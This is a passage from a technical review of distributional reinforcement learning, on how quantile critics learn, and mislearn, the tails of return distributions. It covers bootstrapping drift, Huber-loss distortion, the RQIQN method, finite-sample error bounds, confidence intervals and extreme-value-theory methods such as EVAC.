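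Estimates for states several steps before a catastrophe take even longer to change. Suppose the catastrophe comes 20 steps after a given state and the critic trains on transitions in the order they happen. The first catastrophe changes only the estimates for the last state before it. Each later pass through the sequence can carry the change back by only one state, so the agent must go through the sequence at least 20 times before the first state's estimates change.

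Branching slows the drift further. If only three quarters of the episodes from an earlier state pass through the dangerous state, low targets make up 0.75% of the earlier state's targets instead of 1%, and the drift at τ = 0.5% halves.

Most deep critics train from a replay buffer, a store of past transitions that the algorithm samples at random. The critic can reuse each stored catastrophe many times, so 200,000 updates don't require 200,000 new episodes. But reuse adds no new tail observations, and the estimate moves towards the quantile of the buffer's contents, whatever the true probability is. Sampling catastrophes more often than they occur would move the estimate faster, but it would also shift the quantile unless the algorithm used weights to correct for the oversampling.

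Buffers also discard old transitions. If a catastrophe occurs on average once in 500,000 transitions, a buffer that holds a million contains no catastrophe about 14% of the time. During those periods, the lowest estimates drift back up.

Many deep critics also use a target network, a copy of the critic that supplies the next state's estimates and stays fixed between periodic refreshes. This keeps the targets stable. But information about a catastrophe moves back only one state per refresh, except where the network generalises between similar states. With a refresh every 10,000 updates, that information takes about 200,000 updates to move back 20 states.

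### Errors change level on the way

An error at one quantile level in the next state can appear at a different level in the current state. Suppose an agent moves with equal probability to a state with low returns or one with high returns, and the two ranges don't overlap. The worst returns of the better state then lie just above the current state's median, so if the critic underestimates them, the error appears in the middle of the current state's distribution. Similarly, if the agent has a 10% chance of reaching a dangerous state whose returns are all worse than those elsewhere, an error in that state's median appears at the current state's 5% quantile.

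*Near Minimax Rates for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the quantiles as coupled, because changing one can alter the targets at other states. An accurate tail at one state may therefore depend on accurate middle quantiles at another, which are estimated from more observations. But errors in the tail quantiles can also spread to quantiles that would otherwise be easy to estimate.

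### What the Huber loss does to a quantile

Many deep critics train with the quantile Huber loss, the smoothed pinball loss that Dabney and colleagues introduced with QR-DQN. If u is the target minus the estimate, the loss is |τ − 1{u < 0}| × L(u), where 1{u < 0} is 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise, and

L(u) = u²/2 if |u| ≤ κ, and κ(|u| − κ/2) otherwise.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, still describes this loss as the usual choice. *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) sets the width κ to 1 in all its experiments.

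With the pinball loss, every target on the same side of the estimate contributes a gradient of the same size. With the Huber loss, a target closer than κ contributes a gradient proportional to its distance, so the loss is no longer minimized where a share τ of the targets lies below the estimate. In the running example, the exact 0.5% quantile is −100, and the Huber loss with κ = 1 is smallest at −99.5. The shift is never more than κ, and a shift of at most 1 is negligible when returns differ by 110.

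It matters when returns differ by about κ or less. The next table rescales the example so that ordinary episodes return 0 and the catastrophe, which still has a 1% probability, returns −1.

| Level | Exact quantile | Minimiser of the Huber loss, κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −1 | −0.67 |
| 1.5% | 0 | −0.40 |
| 50% | 0 | −0.01 |

Where the loss is an asymmetric squared error, its minimisers are expectiles, which generalise the mean as quantiles generalise the median. Expectiles should therefore not be used as sample returns, but a bootstrapped critic uses them that way, so a rare catastrophe looks milder and more common than it is.

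Repeating this at every state can shrink the spread almost to zero. Suppose the returns from a state are −0.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, and a critic keeps two outputs, at the 25% and 75% levels. Exact quantile regression gives −0.5 and 0.5 at this state and at every earlier state that leads to it without rewards. The Huber loss with κ = 1 gives −0.25 and 0.25 at this state, and −0.125 and 0.125 at the state before. After ten states, the two outputs are 0.001 apart.

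The experiments in *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* confirm this for expectiles, whose spread collapsed along a chain of states. The usual training with the Huber loss also gave a worse approximation than bootstrapping from a distribution constructed to be consistent with the stored values. This construction, called imputation, requires solving a small optimisation problem to compute the critic's targets.

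A smaller κ reduces the distortion but restores the sharp corner that the loss was meant to remove. Malekzadeh, Plataniotis and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Quantile Huber Loss With Interpretable Parameter Adjustment*, observe that practitioners often set κ by rule of thumb or trial and error. They derive a related loss from the Wasserstein distance between two normal distributions, which represent the noise in the estimate and in the target. They set the new loss's parameter from the estimated noise and test the loss on Atari games and a financial hedging strategy.

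Smoothing doesn't guarantee a unique answer either. *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs* (2024) gives the example of a return that is −1 or 1 with equal probability, where the Huber loss at the median with κ = 0.5 has many minimisers. The exact median of this return is also ambiguous, and the Huber loss doesn't remove that ambiguity.

### Widening the learned distribution

In May 2026, Zhang, Yang and colleagues, in *Quantile Geometry Regularization for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a correction for collapsing distributions. They note that IQN fits each quantile level it draws separately, and that its targets are a finite sample generated by the network itself. They argue that errors build up because quantiles are not Bellman closed, that the Huber loss makes this worse, and that the learned distribution may eventually shrink towards its mean and lose its tails. They illustrate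 this with a four-state chain whose only reward is drawn at the end from an equal mixture of two normal distributions centred at −2 and 2. IQN's distribution at the first state was too narrow.

Their method, RQIQN, guards against errors in the targets. For each level, it minimises the worst expected pinball loss over all distributions within a Wasserstein distance ε of the sampled targets. The solution is simply the ordinary quantile plus a correction that depends on the level. With the distance of order ∞, the correction is

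Δ(τ) = ε(2τ − 1).

This lowers the 5% quantile by 0.9ε, raises the 95% quantile by the same amount and leaves the median and the average over all levels unchanged.

When the distance is of order 2, the correction grows without limit towards the extreme levels, so Zhang and colleagues use a bounded formula by default instead. As printed, this formula is positive at low levels, so in the published loss it raises the lowest quantiles and lowers the highest, which would narrow the learned distribution. It does not widen the gaps between the outputs from which the critic bootstraps, although Zhang and colleagues, who describe it as a correction subtracted from the prediction, state that it still widens them.

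The correction also contains no information about the particular state. If a critic has missed a catastrophe of −100 and predicts a guaranteed return of 10, the order-∞ version lowers its worst quantile to about 10 − ε, just as it does when the return really is guaranteed. Bootstrapping then multiplies the effect, so in a riskless loop with γ = 0.99 the lowest quantile ends up about 100ε too low. Zhang and colleagues limit such effects by reducing ε during training, from 0.67 to 0.05 with their settings for the navigation task below.

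In that task, a simulated boat had to reach a goal among ten obstacles and eight vortices. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five training runs, each tested on 500 episodes. DQN learns only average returns. The adaptive versions choose actions using a lower CVaR level when an obstacle is near.

| Method | Success (%) | Collision (%) | Timeout (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 67 ± 5 | 33 ± 5 | 0.0 ± 0.1 |
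| IQN | 65 ± 23 | 22 ± 10 | 13 ± 29 |
| IQN, adaptive | 71 ± 23 | 15 ± 6 | 14 ± 29 |
| RQIQN | 83 ± 1 | 16 ± 1 | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| RQIQN, adaptive | 86 ± 2 | 14 ± 2 | 0.2 ± 0.3 |

RQIQN was clearly more consistent, but much of its lead in success rate probably comes from a single bad run of IQN. The timeout figures match what we would expect if one run in five timed out in about two thirds of its episodes. Collision rates are the closest thing here to a measure of tail risk, and those of the two adaptive versions differ by less than their variation between runs.

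RQIQN scored higher than IQN on most of the nine Atari games tested. In a comparison of variants on Q*bert, the default scored best and its Huber version came close. The order-∞ version did worse, although its formula follows directly from the theorem. The scores therefore don't confirm that a wider distribution caused the improvement. Apart from the four-state illustration, the experiments also don't compare the learned tails with the true ones.

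### Steadier targets

Targets are also noisy because the critic samples the next state. Suppose it draws 128 independent targets per update, and each has a 5% chance of coming from a branch that leads to disaster. On average, 6.4 targets come from that branch, with a standard deviation of 2.5, so there might be three in one update and ten in the next.

Haußmann and Kandemir reduce this noise by stratifying the targets. They lay the branches end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each as long as its probability, and choose 128 evenly spaced points with a random starting position. The bad branch receives six or seven targets in every update. A branch with a probability of 0.5% receives one target 64% of the time and none otherwise, so its average share still matches its probability.

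They also gave stratified targets to the competing particle critics, which reduced the best competitor's error by factors of 1.2 to 4.9 on eight small test problems. That error is in the shape of each cluster of returns, but stratifying cannot remove the rounding of a rare cluster's probability. Stratifying also requires known transition probabilities or several samples of the next state. An ordinary agent sees only one next state per transition and must average out the noise over many small steps.

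### Learning from complete returns

Training a critic on complete returns, known as Monte Carlo learning, avoids repeated rounding. In the example with A, B1 and B2, 5.6% of the returns from A are catastrophes, and the lowest of ten outputs correctly converges to −100. A single catastrophe also updates the estimates for every state visited in its episode at once. The estimates still contain sampling error and the rounding from a single fit.

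The sampling error can be much larger with complete returns from A, because they don't use what the critic has learned about B1 and B2 from other episodes. Suppose the agent has visited A only 50 times but has reached B1 and B2 so often by other routes that its estimates of their risks are almost exact. If the true catastrophe probability from A is 5.6%, an estimate from the 50 complete returns has a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points. A bootstrapped critic needs the 50 visits only to estimate how often A leads to B2, so its estimate has a standard deviation of 0.28 points.

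With m = 10, this advantage disappears because rounding removes the catastrophe from the estimate. With m = 200, the critic represents 4% and 8% exactly and rounds the probability at A to 5.5%, so bootstrapping is far more accurate. The better method for the tail therefore depends on the resolution and on how much data the states share.

### Accurate means do not imply accurate tails

In *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation*, Rowland, Tang and colleagues found that QTD can estimate average returns better than ordinary temporal-difference learning (TD), which learns only the mean. They compared the two in nine small environments, which combined three kinds of transition with three kinds of reward. QTD used 128 quantiles, and each method used its own best step size. After 1,000 updates, QTD had the smaller mean squared error in all environments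 with random transitions, even where the rewards were deterministic. TD was far better when both were deterministic.

The size of their updates explains why temporal-difference learning (TD) and quantile temporal-difference learning (QTD) do well in different environments. TD moves its estimate in proportion to the error, so one extreme reward can throw it off. A QTD update never exceeds the step size, and QTD did substantially better than TD when rewards had infinite variance. In a deterministic environment, large errors contain no noise, so TD benefits from correcting them quickly. QTD also has a fixed-point bias that TD lacks, and with only one quantile it did worse than TD in several environments. With 16 quantiles, it did about as well as with 128.

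The same bounded updates are a disadvantage in the tail because they cause the lowest estimates to drift slowly. This drift barely affects the mean squared error, because an error of 100 in the lowest of 128 outputs changes the mean by only 0.8.

The mean of the learned quantiles can be exactly right even when the quantiles describe the wrong distribution. Rowland, Tang and colleagues tested a variant, pseudo-QTD, whose targets use only the average of the next state's outputs. Its quantiles converge to those of the immediate reward plus the discounted average of later returns. In a cycle of states with normally distributed rewards, the average of these quantiles still converges to the true mean, because errors above and below it cancel. An agent that computed CVaR from the same outputs would account only for the risk of the next step.

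## What accuracy do the finite-sample theorems guarantee in the tail?

A proof that QTD converges does not show how close its estimates are after a given number of samples. Between July and October 2026, a group of mathematicians centred on Peking University published error bounds for quantile critics with finite data. The main bounds shrink like 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, and the others shrink more slowly. The bounds also differ in how the error depends on the resolution m, which sets how far into the tail the lowest quantile lies.

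### Equal samples from every state

The theorems concern a known policy in a process with finitely many states and actions. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so returns lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). The transition probabilities and reward distributions are unknown, but a simulator supplies n independent samples of the reward and next state for each state-action pair. The estimator uses the observed frequencies in place of the unknown distributions and repeats the quantile-projected Bellman update until the quantiles stop changing.

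This procedure finds the quantile fixed point of the fitted model. The theorems bound the distance between this fixed point and the quantile fixed point of the true process, so the fitted fixed point's distance from the true return quantiles also includes the fixed-point bias.

The bounds assume that every reward has a continuous density that is positive everywhere between 0 and 1. They distinguish two cases, in which the density either stays above some positive constant c₀ over the whole range, as a uniform density does, or falls to zero at both ends without oscillating there, as 6x(1 − x) does. A further technical condition rules out certain coincidences between quantiles and the ends of the reward range.

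### The worst quantile

In July, Cheng, Peng and Zhang proved that with probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error at any state and level is at most

C √(m log(6|S|m/δ) / n),

where |S| is the number of states and C depends on the process but not on m or n. Halving the error takes four times as many samples, and doubling the resolution takes roughly twice as many for the same accuracy.

The factor √m comes from the lowest and highest levels. Under the assumptions, moving a low τ-quantile by one unit of return changes the share of targets below it by at least bτ, for some constant b. The sampling error of that share is about √(τ/n), so the error in the estimated quantile is at most about √(τ/n)/(bτ), or 1/(b√(nτ)). At the lowest level, τ = 1/(2m), this equals √(2m/n)/b. The bound therefore scales with the expected tail count nτ as the error for an exponential tail does. With n = 10,000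 and m = 200, that count is 25 at the lowest level.

In simulations, the error did not grow with m. Cheng, Peng and Zhang used a two-state process with γ = 0.9 and reward densities that vanish at both ends, and ran 1,000 repetitions for each combination of m and n. The worst error fell almost exactly in proportion to 1/√n. At n = 10,000, their fitted lines give a worst error of 0.017 to 0.018 for m = 20, 50 and 100, on returns between 0 and 10. If the error had grown in proportion to √m, it would have more than doubled between m = 20 and m = 100. However, the lowest quantile level at m = 100 is 0.5%, and the process has no rare event that produces returns its ordinary rewards could not.

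The constant C may be so large that the theorem guarantees nothing for any realistic n. Cheng, Peng and Zhang bound C by an expression containing the reciprocal of the smallest return density over a range of quantile levels that extends very far into the tail. For a single state with uniform rewards and γ = 0.9, the range starts at a quarter of the probability that the return is below 0.25. That probability is less than 10⁻³⁸, because dozens of consecutive rewards would have to be near zero. The return density there is below 10⁻³⁰, so the bound on C is above 10³⁰, apart from a fixed numerical factor. The simulated errors suggest that the actual constant is far smaller, but they come from only one example.

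### The same rate for QTD

QTD learns from one transition at a time, without fitting a model. In August, Cheng, Li and colleagues analysed a synchronous version, which draws a fresh transition from every state in each round. After T rounds with a suitable schedule of step sizes, the worst error is of order √(m/T), up to logarithmic factors. This is the same leading dependence as in the July theorem, with T in place of n.

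A calculation for one quantile shows where this √m comes from. Let f be the density of the targets at the quantile and α the step size. Each round reduces the error by a fraction αf on average and adds noise with a variance of about α²τ. Once these effects balance, the variance of the estimate is about ατ/(2f). Since f is at least bτ, the variance is at most α/(2b) for extreme and moderate quantiles alike.

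The error from the starting value does take longer to decay. It lasts about 1/(αf) rounds, which can be proportional to m/α at the lowest level. The schedule therefore uses step sizes K/(t + t₀) with K proportional to m. After T rounds the step size is of order m/T, so the remaining error is of order √(m/T).

The waiting time can be long. Cheng, Li and colleagues require K to be at least a fixed multiple of 4m/(b(1 − γ)), where b is their version of the constant. For m = 200 and γ = 0.99, that expression equals 80,000/b, and T must be much larger than K before the step size becomes small. The bound also applies only after a burn-in period, during which the estimates reach a neighbourhood of the fixed point.

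With a constant step size α, the effect of the starting values decays exponentially, but the error levels off at order √α. With step sizes proportional to t⁻ᵃ, for a between 0 and 1, the error shrinks like T^(−a/2). Simulations of a process with one state and m = 7 confirmed these patterns. The lowest quantile level was therefore 7%, and the main experiment did not vary m.

### Which dependence on m is real?

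The July bound covers every quantile by allowing for the worst one. In October, *Near Minimax Rates for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* separated the dependence on m that comes from this choice of error measure from the dependence that no estimator can avoid. It measures error by the Wasserstein distance of order p. For two critics with m sorted outputs, this is

[(1/m) × sum of |gap between the i-th outputs|ᵖ]^(1/p).

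Larger p gives more weight to large gaps, and p = ∞ counts only the largest. Each error bound has a factor of 1/√n and a factor that depends on m. The table lists the factor that depends on m, and the last column shows how much this factor changes when m increases from 50 to 200.

| Wasserstein order p | Reward density at least c₀ | Reward density zero at both ends | Increase in the third column's bound |
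|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | none |
| 2 | none | none | none |
| 4 | none | m^(1/4) | 41% |
| ∞ (largest gap) | none | m^(1/2) | 100% |

The result for densities of at least c₀ covers even the lowest quantile of a critic with a million outputs. Suppose the estimated and true distribution functions of a reward differ by at most D. Because the density is at least c₀, the two quantile functions differ by at most D/c₀ at every level. We can therefore pair each true reward with an estimated one no more than D/c₀ away. If the transition probabilities are known, every target moves by at most this much, and so does every quantile of the targets. Bootstrapping multiplies the error by at most 1/(1 − γ). Since D is of order 1/√n, the resulting bound does not depend on the number of outputs, m.

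Errors in the transition probabilities need a different argument, based on relative error. If every estimated probability is within 10% of the true one, the estimated τ-quantile is the true quantile at some level between about 0.9τ and 1.1τ. The estimate of a low quantile is therefore off by at most about 0.1/b, however small τ is.

When the reward density falls to zero at the ends, c₀ is zero and the pairing argument fails. Extreme quantiles can then have much larger errors than the rest, but each of them is only one of m. For ordinary samples, the variance formula gives a squared error of about τ/(nf²) at a low level τ. Averaging over the lower levels and changing the variable from τ to the return x gives

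(1/n) ∫ τ/f(q(τ))² dτ = (1/n) ∫ F(x)/f(x) dx.

If the density increases from zero at x = 0, then F(x), the area under it up to x, is at most x f(x). The ratio F(x)/f(x) is therefore at most x, so the integral is finite however quickly the density vanishes, and the average squared error needn't grow with m. For p above 2, the corresponding integral contains a higher power of 1/f and can diverge. The full proof must also account for bootstrapping, because the projected update is guaranteed to shrink errors of order 2 only near the true return distributions.

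The largest gap among m outputs can be √m times the order-2 distance, which gives the m^(1/2) in the last row. This happens when all but one of the outputs are exact. If the average squared error is then v, the remaining output has a squared error of mv, so its error is √m times √v, the order-2 distance.

A matching lower bound shows that the growth for p above 2 is unavoidable in general, up to logarithmic factors. The proof uses two states with γ = 1/2, where the first always leads to the second and the second always leads back to itself. The reward density in the first state is extremely small on a sequence of intervals approaching zero, and the proof uses values of m for which the lowest quantile lies in one of these intervals. In large samples, no estimator can improve on the resulting rate, even if it only has to work for models so close to the true one that n samples barely distinguish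 them.

The lower bound has little relevance to critics of ordinary size. In this construction, the logarithm of m for the j-th interval is roughly e^(j²), so m is already about 10²³ or more for the second interval. The theorem shows that no better exponent holds for all m, but it does not imply that a critic with 200 outputs has 14 times the error of a critic with one.

Another bound on the largest gap does not contain m, but it shrinks more slowly with n. Its rate depends on how steep the reward's quantile function is at the ends. For the density 6x(1 − x), the quantile function rises like the square root of the level, and the bound shrinks like n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many samples.

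### From Wasserstein distance to CVaR

These distances can be converted into errors in CVaR. Let Δ(u) be the gap between the estimated and true quantile functions at level u. Since CVaR at level α is the average of the quantiles below α, its error is at most

(1/α) ∫₀^α |Δ(u)| du ≤ [(1/α) ∫₀^α |Δ(u)|ᵖ du]^(1/p) ≤ α^(−1/p) × Wₚ,

where Wₚ is the Wasserstein distance of order p. The first inequality holds because the average of a set of numbers is never more than the p-th root of the average of their p-th powers. The second extends the integral from the lowest α of the levels to all of them.

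For p = 2, the error in CVaR is at most W₂/√α. Combined with the October bound, this gives an error of order 1/√(αn), so the sample size needed for a given accuracy grows like 1/α. Guaranteeing the same accuracy for CVaR at 0.5% as at 5% therefore takes ten times as many samples, at any resolution. If reward densities are at least c₀, the bound for p = ∞ is better, giving an error of order 1/√n for every α.

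Suppose a critic with 200 outputs has an order-2 error of 0.1. Its CVaR at 5% is then wrong by at most 0.45, but its lowest output could be wrong by 1.41. If the lowest output were wrong by that much, all the others would be exact, and the CVaR at 5%, an average of ten outputs, would be wrong by only 0.14. CVaR's advantage disappears as α approaches 1/m. At α = 0.5%, the CVaR is the lowest output itself, so both errors are bounded by 1.41.

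Comparable theorems for categorical critics, the fixed-grid type that includes C51, appeared earlier. *Near Minimax Rates* credits Rowland and colleagues with a nearly optimal sample-size bound in 2024 for a categorical estimator built from a fitted model. Cheng, Li and colleagues cite a result that categorical temporal-difference learning also reaches the optimal rate. Both results use the order-1 distance, for which the inequality above bounds the CVaR error by at most W₁/α. The sample size sufficient to guarantee a given CVaR error therefore grows like 1/α², so lowering α from 5% to 0.5% multiplies it by a hundred. A direct analysis of CVaR for categorical critics might give a better rate.

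### Confidence intervals for learned quantiles

If its assumptions hold, a confidence interval shows how far off a particular estimate might be, which an error bound with an unknown constant can't do. Cheng, Peng and Zhang constructed intervals for averages of a smooth function of the return. In their simulations, nominal 95% intervals contained the correct value 83% to 86% of the time with n = 10 and at least 93% of the time with n = 100. Their theorem on the accuracy of the normal approximation is much weaker. Its error bound is of order m^(13/4)/n^(1/4), which falls below 1 only when n exceeds about m¹³, or roughly 10¹⁷ samples for m = 20.

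*Online Inference for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) develops two kinds of interval for individual quantiles and for weighted sums of quantiles, such as CVaR. Both work with data from a simulator or from a single long trajectory.

The first kind of interval is valid at a time fixed in advance. It is centered on the average of the QTD estimates over all rounds. Its half-width is 6.75 times a measure of how much the running average moved before reaching its final value, where an ordinary normal interval would use 1.96 standard errors. Using this measure avoids estimating the variance directly.

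If someone watches the interval and stops as soon as it looks favourable, it can miss the true value more often than its stated error rate. The second kind is anytime-valid: with 95% probability, it contains the correct value at every time simultaneously. It is built from bets against each candidate set of quantiles. If a candidate is correct, a share τ of the targets falls below each τ-quantile on average. Each new transition multiplies the stake of one bet by 1 + λ × (observed share − τ) and the stake of an opposite bet by 1 − λ × (observed share − τ). Both bets are fair if the candidate is correct. A fair game that starts with a stake of 1 and can't go negative has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The method therefore discards every candidate against which the average stake has reached 20, and the interval covers the candidates that remain.

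Evidence about an extreme quantile accumulates slowly in this game. Suppose the candidate for the 0.25% quantile is so low that no target falls below it. With the largest permitted bet, λ = 1/2, each visit to the state multiplies the stake by only 1.00125, so the stake takes about 2,400 visits to grow from 1 to 20 on this bet alone. The actual method takes more visits because it divides the initial stake among all states, levels and bet sizes.

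The width of the anytime-valid interval shrinks like √(log log t / t). Cheng and Zhang proved that no method with the same guarantee can improve on this rate in general. Their algorithm keeps counts of rewards in bins instead of storing every transition, and this widens the interval slightly.

Both methods were tested on a 15-state model of blood glucose control, fitted to data from the Simglucose simulator. The target was the 5% quantile of the return in the state of severe hypoglycaemia, with m = 10 and γ = 0.9. Each of the 1,000 repetitions had 500,000 rounds.

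| How the data arise | Coverage, fixed-time | Mean width, fixed-time | Mean width, anytime-valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every state in every round | 95.0% | 0.007 | 0.019 |
| One random state per round | 94.9% | 0.062 | 0.049 |
| A single trajectory | 98.2% | 1.134 | 0.276 |

The anytime-valid intervals contained the correct value in every repetition. On a single trajectory, only 0.55% of steps are in the hypoglycaemic state, so 500,000 rounds include about 2,800 visits to it, compared with 500,000 under equal sampling. The difference in visits alone would make an interval about 13 times as wide. The anytime-valid interval became 15 times as wide, but the fixed-time interval became more than 160 times as wide. Cheng and Zhang suggest that rare visits prolong the influence of QTD's starting values. Online batch means, another standard method for error bars, also had a nominal coverage of 95%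 but covered the correct value in only 24% of the trajectory runs.

A second application estimated the worst outcomes of Belgian electricity settlement prices from about 175,000 quarter-hourly records, with m = 20. For CVaR at 10% in one state, the fixed-time interval was 4.98 to 5.51 and the anytime-valid interval was 5.31 to 5.40, on a scale of 0 to 10. Both intervals refer to the quantile fixed point, so if the critic has too few outputs to represent a catastrophe, a valid and very narrow interval can surround a value that omits it.

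Peng and Zhang (2026), in *Online Inference in Distributional Temporal-Difference Learning*, avoid this bias by not limiting the number of outputs. Their algorithm stores a whole distribution for each state. After a transition from s to s′ with reward r, it discounts the distribution at s′, shifts it by r, and mixes a small share of the result into the distribution at s. They use a form of bootstrap to get confidence intervals from the spread of many copies of the algorithm. All the copies process the same trajectory, but at each transition, each copy randomly either skips the update or doubles its step size.

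The theory needs weaker assumptions for CVaR than for quantiles. A small error in the distribution function changes CVaR by −1/α times the integral of that error up to the α-quantile, so local errors can average out. The resulting change in a quantile depends on the error at a single point, divided by the density there. Peng and Zhang therefore allow discrete rewards for CVaR, as long as the α-quantile is unique, but require a continuous return density for quantiles. If the running example's returns are rescaled to their range, the CVaR result covers α = 5% but not α = 1%, because every value between the catastrophe and the ordinary return is a 1% quantile.

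This bootstrap, like the ordinary statistical one, can't reveal a catastrophe that is missing from the data. The proof keeps α fixed while the trajectory length grows without limit, so it does not apply when the tail holds only a few observations.

### Rare catastrophes and the assumptions

The density assumptions in the quantile theorems exclude the running example but allow a continuous version of it, with a low density of rewards between the catastrophe and the ordinary outcome. However, the constants in the theorems are then very large. Suppose the lowest reward density is c₀ = 0.0001 and γ = 0.9. The bound D/(c₀(1 − γ)) from the pairing argument then guarantees an error of at most 0.1 only if D is at most one in a million. Guaranteeing such a small D with 95% probability takes about 1.8 trillion samples of the reward. The estimator may be far more accurate at levels away from the gap,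 as the sample quantile is in the running example, but the uniform bound also has to cover levels next to the gap.

A catastrophe can also come from a rare transition. The October bound on the largest gap that does not contain m does contain the smallest positive transition probability, p*, through the quantity

h = (16/p*) √(log(4|S|/δ) / n),

capped at 1. With ten states, 95% confidence and p* = 1%, h stays at its cap until n exceeds 17 million. For p* = 0.01%, the figure is 170 billion. Until then, this bound does not improve with more data.

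The theorems for quantile critics also do not cover neural networks. Cheng and Zhang leave function approximation and continuous state spaces to future work, and Cheng, Peng and Zhang leave learning from logged data without a simulator to future work. The theorems for the fitted model assume n samples of every action in every state, but a logged data set may contain few or no examples of the actions that lead to a catastrophe.

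Sampling every state equally removes much of the data scarcity that makes tails hard to learn. Suppose a catastrophe requires two successive transitions, each with a probability of 1%. We expect one catastrophe in 10,000 complete episodes. If we instead draw 10,000 simulator samples from each of the two states, we expect 100 examples of each transition, and the product of the estimated probabilities has a relative error of about 14%. An agent that learns only from its own episodes reaches the second state about once in 100 episodes, so it needs about a million episodes to collect 10,000 samples there.

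## Can extreme value theory supply the missing tail?

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that estimates events rarer than most of those in the data, such as hundred-year floods. Its peaks-over-threshold method fits a curve to moderately bad outcomes and extends it to the worst ones. In 2,000 episodes, about 100 returns fall in the worst 5% but only two in the worst 0.1%. The method uses all 100 to estimate the 0.1% tail.

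### The theorem

The theory is usually written for large losses. A loss is a return with its sign reversed, so a loss above 10 is a return below −10. Choose a threshold u, and let the excess Y be the amount by which a loss exceeds u. In the generalized Pareto distribution (GPD), the probability of an excess larger than y is

P(Y > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

or e^(−y/σ) if ξ = 0. The scale σ sets the size of a typical excess, and the shape ξ is the tail index. With a positive ξ the tail falls like a power of y, and with a negative ξ no excess can be larger than σ/|ξ|. The mean excess is σ/(1 − ξ), which is finite only if ξ is below 1.

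The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, from the mid-1970s, justifies this choice of curve. Suppose we take the largest loss among n independent episodes, subtract one constant and divide by another, where both constants may depend on n. The theorem requires the distribution of the result to approach a limit that is not a single point as n grows. If it does, the largest difference between the excess distribution function and that of a GPD shrinks to zero as u rises towards the largest possible loss. Smith and Weissman explain in *Extreme Values* that this condition is also necessary.

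The normal, lognormal and Student t distributions all meet the condition, but the running example does not. With enough episodes, its largest loss is almost certainly 100, and rescaling that loss cannot spread a single point into a limiting distribution with more than one value.

### From the threshold to CVaR

Let p be the probability of a loss above u. A loss above u + y then has a probability of about p(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ). Setting this equal to the tail level α and solving for y gives the quantile, as a loss:

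VaR loss = u + (σ/ξ)(s^ξ − 1), where s = p/α.

The excesses over this higher loss also follow a GPD. Its shape is again ξ, and its scale has grown to σs^ξ, so the mean excess beyond the quantile is σs^ξ/(1 − ξ). Adding this to the quantile and reversing the sign gives the CVaR of the return:

CVaR(α) = −[u + (σ/ξ)(s^ξ − 1) + σs^ξ/(1 − ξ)]

Suppose 5% of losses exceed u = 10 and σ = 2. For CVaR at 0.1%, s = 5%/0.1% = 50. If ξ = 0.2, then s^ξ is 2.19 and the quantile is a loss of 21.9. The mean excess beyond it is 5.5, so the CVaR is about −27. If ξ = 0.4, the CVaR is about −45.

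| Shape ξ | CVaR at 1% | CVaR at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −14.0 | −16.2 |
| 0 | −15.2 | −19.8 |
| 0.2 | −17.2 | −27.3 |
| 0.4 | −20.9 | −44.8 |

The shape parameter ξ matters more the further the curve extends beyond the data, and it is hard to estimate. With k excesses, its maximum-likelihood estimate has a standard deviation of about (1 + ξ)/√k. If the true ξ is 0.2 and there are 100 excesses, the standard deviation is about 0.12, so an estimate of 0.1 or 0.3 would not be unusual.

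The next table compares the standard deviations of 0.1% CVaR estimates from 2,000 episodes, assuming the GPD is exact beyond the threshold. The GPD columns use large-sample approximations.

| Shape ξ | True CVaR | Average of the two worst returns | GPD, shape estimated | GPD, shape known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −27 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.4 | −45 | 27 | 16 | 5 |

For the lighter tail, the fit barely improves on averaging two returns, because uncertainty about the shape cancels most of the benefit of using the other 98. The improvement is larger for the heavier tail, and it would be much larger for both tails if the shape were known, for example from similar problems.

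### Choosing the threshold

The generalized Pareto distribution may not describe excesses over a low threshold well, which biases the estimate. Raising the threshold reduces this bias but leaves fewer excesses to fit, which increases the variance.

The normal distribution illustrates the bias. Its limiting shape is ξ = 0, but a GPD that matches the mean and variance of its worst 5% has ξ = −0.13. That GPD allows no return more than 5.2 standard deviations below the mean, although the normal distribution has no such limit. The GPD's CVaR at 0.1% is still within 1% of the true value, and the error becomes serious only further out in the tail.

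Statisticians often choose the threshold by looking at a plot, which is impractical when the policy changes thousands of times during training. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (Davar, Godin and Garrido, 2024) uses an automated rule. It tries 20 thresholds, which cut off between the worst 21% and the worst 2% of losses. At each threshold it fits a GPD and applies the Anderson–Darling test, which measures the distance between the fitted and observed distributions with extra weight on the ends. The rule looks for the lowest threshold above which the tests reveal no poor fit. With 2,000 episodes, the number of excesses falls from 420 at the lowest threshold to 40 at the highest, and the standard deviation of the estimated shape rises from 0.06 to 0.19 if ξ is 0.2.

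### A GPD inside the critic

The first attempts to put a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) inside a bootstrapped critic date from 2023 and 2024. *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (Somavaji NS, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the extreme-valued actor-critic (EVAC). EVAC adds two outputs to an ordinary quantile critic, the shape and scale of a GPD for each state and action. The threshold is the critic's own 4% quantile.

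EVAC builds a training target by drawing a return for the next state. With probability 96% it takes one of the critic's quantiles above the threshold, and otherwise it draws an excess from the GPD and subtracts it from the threshold. The rest of the update is ordinary bootstrapped quantile regression. EVAC refits the GPD by maximum likelihood to samples of the critic's quantiles below the threshold. The policy maximises the critic's CVaR at 5%.

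The tests used three simulated robots and two navigation tasks. A robot that moved too fast or leaned too far received a penalty of 30 or 50 with a probability of 5% at each step. The navigation tasks had circular hazard areas with a penalty probability of 5% or 3%. The table compares EVAC with three other quantile-critic methods, with results averaged over five trained agents. For each task, the comparison columns show the lowest failure rate and the highest reward among the three, which may come from different methods.

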